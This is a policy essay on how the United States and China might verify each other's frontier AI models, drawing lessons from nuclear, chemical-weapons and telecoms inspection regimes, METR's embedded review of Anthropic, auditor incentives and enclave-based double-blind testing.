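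The UN panel includes people from both powers but has no laboratory. Its mandate is to assess existing research, much as the UN's climate panel does. It could explain why testers disagree about a model, but it has no authority to ask for the model's weights. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, introduced its first report at a conference in Geneva in July 2026. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session, he stresses that the 40 experts are independent of any government or company, and he calls for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks".

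China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China has presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and agree on common rules. If it began testing models, it would have the reverse of the network's problem, because American companies would be no more willing to send weights to Shanghai than Chinese companies are to send theirs to CAISI.

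Each of these bodies would need a different treaty, different staff and a much bigger building before it could test a closed model for both powers. Bodies in other fields went through that process decades ago, and their records are a better guide to what would happen.

### How the nuclear agency handles secrets

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections, known as safeguards, to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal designs from their civilian nuclear industries. Partly for that reason, the agency's standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, has many rules about secrecy.

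A state first submits documents that declare its nuclear material and describe the plants that hold it. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a drawing is especially sensitive, the state can keep it on its own premises and let inspectors read it there.

The state being inspected also has a say in who inspects it. The agency's director general proposes inspectors by name, and the state can reject any of them or withdraw its consent later. The director general can refer repeated refusals to the agency's board, but the board cannot make the state admit a particular inspector. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The director general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision, but Iran did not reverse it.

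On a routine visit, inspectors go to agreed points in the plant. They compare the accounts with what is there, measure material and check the agency's own cameras and seals. Officials of the state may accompany them, and the inspectors may not operate the plant's equipment. Since 1997 many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which opens more places to inspection. In return, a state can ask for "managed access", which lets it cover equipment or keep inspectors out of part of a room, provided the inspectors can still establish what they came to check.

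Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces with small cloths that pick up invisible particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency's laboratory outside Vienna gives each sample a code and sends portions to laboratories in several member states. Scientists there identify the particles without knowing which country or plant they came from.

At headquarters, only staff who need a piece of information for their work may see it. The agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information, and this duty continues after they leave. The agency can dismiss an employee who breaks it, but has no criminal court of its own.

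The 35 governments on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which in practice always include the United States and China, receive the agency's conclusions and the details they need to act on them. The public gets a short annual statement. The agency may publish even summary figures about a state's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the state agrees. Information is harder to keep confidential once a report reaches the board, and the agency's restricted reports on Iran usually reach journalists within hours.

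An AI agency could copy much of this. A company could keep its training records at home and let inspectors read them there. Graders could score answers labelled only by code, without knowing which model wrote them, though an experienced grader might recognise a model by its style. The veto over inspectors would cause more difficulty. The IAEA can replace a rejected inspector because physicists and chemists from many countries can weigh plutonium. Most people who know how to test a leading AI model work in the United States, Britain or China, so few competent testers would remain if each rival rejected nationals of the other and its allies.

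A bigger reason for doubt is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections. The United States and China have both volunteered some civilian sites, but they can exclude any site that matters to their security. The International Atomic Energy Agency has therefore spent most of its history guarding the secrets of countries like Japan, and has never had to examine the most valuable secrets of the United States or China.

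The International Atomic Energy Agency has been reluctant to hold weapons secrets. When Libya gave up its weapons programme at the end of 2003, it handed over drawings of a nuclear warhead, apparently of Chinese origin, which it had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The agency put the drawings under seal, and an American aircraft flew them to the United States in January 2004. An AI agency that ran its own tests would have to keep model weights, which are as dangerous to hold as those drawings were.

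### Do states tell more to a body that can keep a secret?

Governments might still share more with an international body than its critics expect. A government that learns from a spy or a satellite that another country is breaking the rules would like others to know, but publishing the evidence could expose the spy or show what the satellite can see. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international body can get around this problem if it can receive the intelligence, act on it and keep it from spreading.

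Carnegie and Carson tested the idea on the IAEA. For decades the agency had relied mainly on what states declared about themselves, and in 1991 it was embarrassed to learn that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear programme. Its director general, Hans Blix, then persuaded the board that the agency could use intelligence from members, and he limited the number of staff who saw it. They collected data on intelligence that states disclosed to the agency and compared it with the full set of known proliferation cases. After the agency strengthened its protections for intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

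In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste sites, and the agency's board saw the photographs in a closed session in February 1993. The board asked for an inspection of the sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American intelligence had improved the agency's knowledge but had not gotten its inspectors into the sites.

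The effect of the new secrecy rules is hard to isolate in the statistical evidence because they came in just after the discovery in Iraq and the end of the Cold War. Both events gave governments other reasons to help the agency, so the rules were probably only part of the cause.

The finding also applies better to reporting on a rival's model than to submitting one's own for testing. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese laboratory was hiding a dangerous model, a discreet agency would be a good place to take that information. It is much less clear that an American company would give the same agency its own weights, since revealing a rival's secrets is easier than revealing one's own. Carnegie and Carson's book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to trade disputes, in which the secrets are often firms' own costs and prices. That case is closer to sharing weights,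 although a competitor who learns a firm's prices has not acquired its product.

They also warn that a body that relies on its members' intelligence gives influence to whichever members have the most of it, since those members decide what the body hears about. In practice, the United States has usually had this influence.

### Iraq: a member uses the inspectors

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was an extreme case of such dependence. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts and paid their salaries. An American U-2 spy plane took its aerial photographs. Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, and the inspectors could hardly have found them without this help. By most accounts, UNSCOM destroyed more of Iraq's weapons than the Gulf War bombing had.

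Some of the people who helped UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq, also worked for American intelligence. Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post in March 1999 that American intelligence had for three years used the inspection teams as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories sent pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. The American technicians who installed and repaired the relays hid antennas in them to pick up military communications.

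UNSCOM also ran its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. According to Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer who led many of the inspections, the Americans took over the operation in 1998 and shared little of what they heard with UNSCOM.

That December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The military analyst William Arkin argued in The Washington Post that the list of targets, which included the units protecting Saddam Hussein, reflected intelligence that the inspections had made possible. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, often to obstruct its work, and the accusation now turned out to be partly true. UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

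The United States could spy from inside UNSCOM because UNSCOM could not do its job without American equipment. An AI testing body would be in the same position if it borrowed its testers from CAISI and its servers from an American cloud company. China would then have to consider that a maintenance engineer might be spying for the United States.

The Security Council tried to correct this in UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. The reform was sensible, and UNMOVIC did not suffer a similar scandal. But the reform had only a short trial, because UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003. Independent staff also cost more and are hard to recruit. An AI body would have to compete for them with companies that pay some of the highest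 salaries in the world.

### The Hague: a member attacks the inspectors

Hiring independent staff does not stop a member from attacking the body from outside. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that its members, including Russia, have given up chemical weapons. In April 2018 it was working on two cases that embarrassed Moscow: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and an alleged chemical attack in Douma by Russia's ally Syria.

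On 10 April four Russian military intelligence officers landed in Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. They rented a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. An antenna in the boot, covered by a coat, was connected to equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught them on 13 April and put them on a flight to Moscow the same day. The Dutch government published the details in October, along with evidence that the team planned to go on to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia said the men had been on a routine visit.

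The day after the expulsions, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced what he said were the Spiez laboratory's confidential findings on the Skripal samples. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug that Western armies had once stocked. The OPCW replied that the substance had been in a control sample, which it had sent to check the laboratory's accuracy. Wherever Lavrov got his information, the episode shows that someone who gets hold of only a few pages of a test record can quote the most misleading part, and the testing body then has to disclose more of its procedure to answer.

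The equivalent would be easy to arrange in an AI test. Test questions often include controls, such as harmless requests that a model should answer, and a leaked extract could present the model's answers to them as proof of danger.

The Dutch operation succeeded because the host state had a competent intelligence service that wanted to protect its guest. The OPCW did not catch the team itself. An international body therefore needs a host with a good intelligence service, although the example of Crypto AG is a reason to worry about such a host. The OPCW's location also made it easier to target, because anyone can book a room or a parking space next to an office in the middle of a city. A test site for AI models would be better protected with a fence and open land around it.

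Russian intelligence has also tried to place an officer inside an international body. In 2022 the Dutch authorities stopped a man using a Brazilian identity who was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court, also in The Hague. They identified him as a Russian military intelligence officer who had spent years building his cover. An AI body that hired a few hundred people would have to assume that some applicants were spies.

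Members can also openly try to remove a body's leader. In April 2002 the United States forced a vote that removed the OPCW's director general, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the organisation. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the post. The head of an AI testing body would know that an unwelcome verdict on an American or Chinese model could end their career.

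### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Even with loyal staff and a good host, an international body testing AI models could not rely on the methods that make nuclear inspection work, because most of them depend on a kilogram of plutonium being in only one place at a time.

The basic method is accounting. Inspectors take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. Suppose a store starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should hold 105. If inspectors find 97, then

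100 + 20 − 15 − 97 = 8 kilograms

are missing. That is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in making it.

If a thief copies a model's weights, the same sum shows nothing missing, because the laboratory still has its own complete copy. Nothing on the site has changed, including the file's hash, so no audit of what remains there can reveal the theft.

| Nuclear procedure | Why it works for plutonium | Why it fails for weights |
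|---|---|---|
| Balancing the accounts | Stolen material is missing from the stock | A copy leaves the original complete |
| Seals and cameras | Material has to leave through a door | A copy can leave through a cable |
| Monthly checks | Making a bomb takes time after the theft | A thief can use a copy almost at once |
| Wiping surfaces for particles | Traces can last for years | Copying leaves no residue, and an insider may be able to alter the logs |
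| Recovering what was stolen | The thief no longer has it | The thief may have made more copies |

Detection on the IAEA's timescale would be too slow for a stolen AI model. The IAEA aims to detect a theft of weapons-ready plutonium within about a month, roughly the time a state might need to turn it into a bomb. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over 13 minutes, and would then need only a couple of AI servers to run it.

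Nuclear accounting is imprecise. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, which is why the agency also uses cameras and seals. Each method helps make up for the limits of the others. A camera records what passes through the door while the accounts are uncertain, and a particle on a cloth can reveal what both have missed. None of these methods works for model weights, and the reason is the same for all of them.

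An AI agency would therefore have to prevent copying, since it could not count on detecting it afterwards. One way is to limit the speed of the site's outside connection, as described earlier. Each power could check that limit without having to trust an inspector's calculations.

The nuclear inspection rule that would help most lets inspectors examine sensitive drawings on site instead of taking copies. An AI agency that followed it would leave the weights at the company and send its inspectors there, so its headquarters would never hold a copy that could be stolen. But the company could then read the relying side's secret test questions, just as in direct testing.

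## Independent testing organisations and whether rivals accept their verdicts

Private testers already go to the companies whose models they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company began giving a team from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. An organisation like METR could do such work for a rival government without waiting for a treaty. It would still have to settle who pays it, who clears its staff, what it may see and what it may publish.

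### Money, clearances and access

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a tester that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to give them good results. METR partly avoids this problem by relying on donations. METR's *Updates* mention about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, and Chinese officials would want to know who the donors were.

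Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest a common fund into which each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the testers so that no company could pick a lenient one. American and Chinese companies could pay into the same fund, though the Americans spend more and might expect more say.

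Clearances are harder to arrange. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, some people in private industry can get them, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult and sometimes impossible outside government. Between rivals, a tester might need to satisfy both governments, and each would see a clearance from the other as a sign that the tester worked for the other's intelligence services. A private tester could avoid much of the problem by not running tests related to nuclear weapons or the most sensitive cyberattack tests. Many tests of biological risk, such as checking how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, need no clearance.

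Independent testers' access to models varies a great deal. For its test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of query access, with the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A foreign government reading that summary would mostly be trusting Anthropic's own account of the model.

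Deeper access makes a tester a more attractive target for spies. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it counts both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security. A tester that held secrets from both the United States and China would have to withstand much more capable attackers.

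### What METR could not publish

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

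Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers at least know that a lot is missing.

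The missing evidence matters because the published figures can be explained in more than one way. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. To choose between these explanations, a Chinese analyst would need the sort of detail that Anthropic removed, including intermediate measurements and estimates of progress in algorithms.

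Anthropic also controlled part of what METR investigated. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. Anthropic had also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR's staff also have close social ties to AI companies, as METR admits, and share an office building with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded testers to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

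But METR has used its access to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR's access let it compare this with the private version, which described a larger speed-up as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

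All this happened between an American company and an American non-profit that were on good terms. If METR were reporting to Beijing, Anthropic would have more reason to redact, since Chinese developers are among those it does not want to speed up. The US government might then add more redactions. Beijing would receive a conclusion without most of the best evidence for it, from an organisation it has no history of trusting.

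### A tester that wants to be invited back

METR takes no fee from Anthropic for this work, but it needs the company to give it access again. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it contested redactions.

Suppose companies submit 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and a tester finds 18 of the 20 with no false alarms. If it reports all its alarms, it calls 82 models safe, and 2 of those are dangerous. If this pressure leads it to hide half of its alarms, it calls 91 models safe, and 11 of those are dangerous.

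| What the tester does with its 18 alarms | Models it calls safe | Dangerous models among them | Risk behind the word "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports them all | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Hides half | 91 | 11 | 12.1% |
| Hides them all | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A tester can lose less by hiding an alarming result than by reporting it. Suppose future access to a company's models is worth 100 to the tester, and a bad report carries a 30% chance of losing it. The expected loss from honest reporting is then 30. If the tester hides the result, there might be a 10% chance that someone exposes it and does 200 worth of damage to the tester's reputation, for an expected loss of 20. The tester may not even have to lie, since test results are often unclear and it can give the company the benefit of the doubt. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the results, might cut the chance of losing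 access to 5%, which would reduce the expected loss from honest reporting to 5.

The government relying on the test cannot see how many alarms the tester hides. Suppose it would block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it suspects the tester of hiding more than about 38% of its alarms, it will block even the models that the tester calls safe, so the test will not affect its decision, even if the tester is honest. The government would still believe a verdict of "dangerous", because this tester has no reason to invent one.

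Accountants have faced the same pressure. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, ignored signs of fraud. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. The common fund would remove this dependence on fees, and Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate testers between companies after a set period. Neither measure stops a company from refusing access, so the fund would also need a rule that companies must admit whichever tester it sends.

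### Boiler inspectors and assurance levels

Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and this association became the first TÜV. Its successors now inspect products such as cars, lifts and medical devices. They also have laboratories in China, where manufacturers pay them to test goods for export because foreign buyers and regulators want the certificate.

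The boiler owners had good reasons to want an honest inspector, because an explosion would wreck their own factories and the inspectors' association was also the insurer. They also had little to hide, since an inspector could not take away a copy of a boiler. The developer of a dangerous AI model has a great deal to hide, and may suffer much less than the people the model harms.

TÜV's record also shows what can happen when the customer pays the inspector. In September 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified that the mining company Vale's dam at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. In emails that investigators obtained, engineers at the subsidiary doubted the dam's stability and expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD has denied responsibility for the disaster.

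Certificates would be more useful to a foreign government if they stated how much the inspector had taken on trust. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, worked with researchers from many other organisations on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading ones.

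At level 4 the auditors must be able to rule out any significant deception by the company. They would have to establish that the model they tested is the one in use, that nobody has altered the logs, and that the company is not running an undeclared model elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers neither level 3 nor level 4 feasible yet. This is a serious obstacle to testing between rivals, because each government starts out suspecting the other side of cheating. A level 2 audit might satisfy an insurer or a customer, but Beijing or Washington would probably want level 4 before relying on a result in a matter of national security.

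The paper also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accounting firms for the United States. For more than a decade, China kept PCAOB inspectors from seeing Chinese accounting firms' papers, citing state secrets among other reasons. Chinese companies then risked removal from American stock exchanges under a 2020 American law. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed.

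China will admit a rival's inspectors if refusing would do it enough harm. But shortly before China agreed to inspections, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. AI developers could similarly sell some certified models abroad and keep their most sensitive ones at home.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes making market access depend on independent testing. A neutral technical body would write standards for three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test American and Chinese models against these standards before release and certify those that passed. The United States could enforce the scheme for open Chinese models by requiring cloud companies and download sites to host only certified ones. China might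 set up a similar system or use the American one.

Both sides would gain commercially. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and the American company Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. MacCarthy expects each government to ban the other's models unless it has some assurance that they are safe.

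It is less clear how neutral the scheme would be. MacCarthy does not name a standards body that both governments would accept, and the certificates he would require for open Chinese models are American. The bans he wants to prevent also stem from fears of espionage. Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models because of alleged flaws that would let the United States watch them, and American agencies bar Chinese models from government systems partly because they fear Chinese spying. A certificate that a model would not help to build a biological weapon does nothing about these fears. In three earlier disputes over foreign technology, companies tried to address such fears with outside inspection.

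### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford, in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, whom the British government vetted to its highest level of clearance. The staff examined the source code of equipment that Huawei sold in Britain and reported flaws to both the company and the government. Rival powers testing AI models could divide the roles in the same way, with the side that owns the model paying for the tests and the side that relies on the results vetting the testers.

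A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei's own employees were checking the company. The government responded by setting up an oversight board, which first met in 2014. Its chair was a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Other members came from government departments and British phone companies. Every year outside accountants checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre.

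The centre found many problems in Huawei's equipment. For example, the board reported in 2019 that the centre's staff had found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common piece of encryption software, in one product, including old versions with known flaws. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks of using Huawei's equipment. British officials blamed the flaws on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

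For years the centre also struggled to show that the source code it was reading had produced the software running in British networks. Huawei's process for converting source code into a program that a machine can run was so untidy that repeating it did not reliably give the same program. An AI tester has the same difficulty when it cannot prove that the model it examined is the one the company uses.

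In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. In May the United States banned foreign factories that used American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence. British officials advised that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and said they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

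The technical work in Banbury succeeded in giving the British government a detailed and unflattering account of Huawei's products, which the government used in its January 2020 decision. Sanctions by a third country, the United States, then changed the equipment that the centre would have to test. Washington and many Conservative members of parliament were already pressing for a ban, so the technical reason may also have been a convenient justification. Nothing the centre could have found in July 2020 would have prevented the ban.

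### Kaspersky moves to Zurich

Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, sells antivirus software that needs wide access to a customer's computer and sends suspicious files back to the company for analysis. In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove the software, and the next month newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to look for American secrets. Kaspersky denied helping the hackers.

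The company responded with a transparency programme. From 2018 it moved the storage and processing of European customers' suspicious files to data centres in Zurich, and later did the same for customers in other regions, including the United States. It opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could inspect its source code. One of the large accounting firms examined how the company produced its updates, and TÜV Austria certified its data security.

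In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, from 29 September, from updating it for existing customers. The department was mainly concerned about what Russia could do in future. It argued that Russian law gave the government power over the company, whose staff could install harmful software on customers' computers or withhold essential updates. Kaspersky had offered to let an outside party verify its products, but the department concluded that no such measure would deal with the risk. Kaspersky complained that the decision rested on the political climate and "theoretical concerns".

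There was no public sign that the inspections in Zurich had failed. But an inspector can examine only code that already exists, and antivirus companies send out new code many times a day. The verdict was irrelevant because the American government was asking what Moscow might order the company to send out later, which was at least a reasonable question.

An AI model stays the same for longer, which helps the tester. A test can show the relying side what a given model can do, and the result remains true of that model. But testing the current version will not reassure that side if its real fear is what the owner will do with the next one.

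### Oracle reads TikTok's code

In 2022, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, proposed a more ambitious plan to the US government, under which TikTok would keep American users' data on servers run by the American software company Oracle. Oracle would also inspect the app's source code and build the app from that same code, which would have avoided the trouble in Banbury. A separate American subsidiary would manage the data, and the US government could have the app shut down for some violations. TikTok said it had spent about $2 billion on the plan.

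This time the technical work itself was in doubt. The government told a court in 2024 that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it, while ByteDance's engineers kept changing it. Officials also thought they could not check whether ByteDance was keeping to the agreement, and they did not trust it to do so.

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later ByteDance handed the business to a new company in which it kept just under 20%, and Oracle took 15%. Oracle also kept the job of checking the code. An accountant would consider an inspector that owns part of the business it inspects to have a serious conflict of interest. But the government's main worry had been who controlled the app, and it accepted Oracle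 in both roles once control had changed.

Even a quick and complete review would probably not have saved the original plan, since most of the government's objections concerned ByteDance's obligations to Beijing. A tester working between the United States and China could not remove objections of this kind, because neither country will sell its leading AI companies to the other. It would do better to work on questions that a test can settle, such as whether a model can find flaws in industrial control software without human help.

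### Whose word a suspicious government believes

Even when a test can settle the question, the side relying on the result has to believe the tester. Kydd (2002), a political scientist, used game theory in *Which Side Are You On?* to work out when one side in a dispute will believe a mediator. The paper starts with two historical cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who leaned towards Britain, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The Argentine leader did not believe him, and Britain fought. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept a deal over Kosovo, in part because Russian officials warned that NATO was ready to invade. Chernomyrdin leaned towards Serbia, so he had no reason to exaggerate the threat.

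In the model, one side holds 60% of something and can give up part of it to avoid a war. It does not know whether its opponent is willing to fight. A mediator has a guess that is right 60% of the time, and can tell the truth or lie about it. The more the first side demands, the more likely the opponent is to attack.

Solving the model with the numbers in Kydd's illustration shows why a mediator may be tempted to lie. The first side will demand 50% if it believes a report that the opponent is probably unwilling to fight, but only about 42% if it believes a report that the opponent is probably willing. Suppose the mediator privately thinks the opponent is probably unwilling. Telling the truth leads to a 20% chance of war, and lying reduces that to about 3%. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always say that the opponent is ready to fight. The first side can work this out,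 so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

The mediator becomes believable when it also wants the first side to do well. With the same numbers, it has to value the first side's share between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as highly as the first side does. A mediator below that range would lie to keep the peace, and one above it would encourage the first side to demand too much.

A tester that mainly wants to keep an AI agreement alive is in a similar position. It will be tempted to call every model safe, since a bad verdict might end the talks, and both governments will know this. By Kydd's reasoning, China would believe a tester that called an American model safe if that tester shared China's interests and would have been quick to report a danger. For the same reason, findings about a Chinese model from CAISI, the American testing centre, are easier for Washington to believe than for Beijing.

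This makes access harder to arrange, because an American company would be reluctant to trust its weights to a tester whose reassurance China would believe. Singapore has the opposite problem, because Washington might trust it with a model but Beijing might not believe its assurance that the model was safe.

Kydd gives a reason a state might admit a mediator that favours its opponent. NATO wanted Russia's help over Kosovo because Milosevic would believe Russia. A state with something to hide would prefer to refuse, but refusing gains it nothing if everybody takes refusal as a sign of weakness. The AI equivalent would be a general understanding that a company which refuses a test must have a dangerous model. That would be hard to establish for deep tests, because a company with a safe model also has good reason to keep its weights from testers friendly to a rival. It might work for tests that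 need only query access, where the company risks less and has a weaker excuse for refusing.

A biased mediator is useful for convincing the side it favours, but less useful when each side has to be persuaded to trust the other. Kydd's later work, published in 2006, looked at two sides that would each cooperate if they were sure the other would not take advantage of them. Bias does harm here because a mediator that favours one side may vouch for it even when that side plans to cheat. A mediator that wants cooperation no matter what will vouch for everybody. A mediator can build trust if it favours neither side and would rather see no deal than see either side cheated.

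A testing organisation could earn that reputation before anyone trusted it with secrets, by running the kind of public test suggested earlier for Singapore and being equally blunt about American and Chinese open models. It would have to keep its funding and its access to closed models despite the complaints. If it had given failing results to models from both countries and was still operating some years later, both governments would have better evidence of its independence than any declaration could provide.

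## Sealed computing hardware in place of a trusted person

Even a tester with a long record of fairness has staff whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. The work that would otherwise show them secrets could be done in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to hide its code and data even from whoever operates the machine. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running. Cloud companies already rent out machines with enclaves to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data.

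### From encrypted weights to a score

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that takes two numbers, outputs only which is larger, and then deletes everything. One millionaire starts the program in an enclave, both check the attestation, and each sends in their balance.

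A test between rivals would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the software and on what may come out, such as a single score. They can write it using a mock model and made-up questions.
2. One side, or a host, starts the software in an enclave. The processor takes a hash (the short fingerprint described earlier) of each layer as it loads. The enclave also creates a pair of keys, so that anyone can encrypt a message to it but only the enclave can decrypt it.
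3. Each side requests an attestation, which contains the hashes and the enclave's public key. The chip signs it with a secret key of its own. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.
4. If everything matches, the owning side sends its encrypted weights and the relying side sends its encrypted questions.
5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, releases the score and shuts down. The key that protected its memory disappears.

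An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless, so each side has to inspect it beforehand. A few lines in the test code could copy weights into the result, and a few lines in the code that runs the model could save the questions. Both sides also need to check the operating system, for example to make sure nobody can log in remotely. A hash is only useful if an inspector can rebuild the program from its source and get the same hash, which Huawei's laboratory in Banbury struggled to do.

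The code may be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code while software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send anything out, such as adding two tables of numbers.

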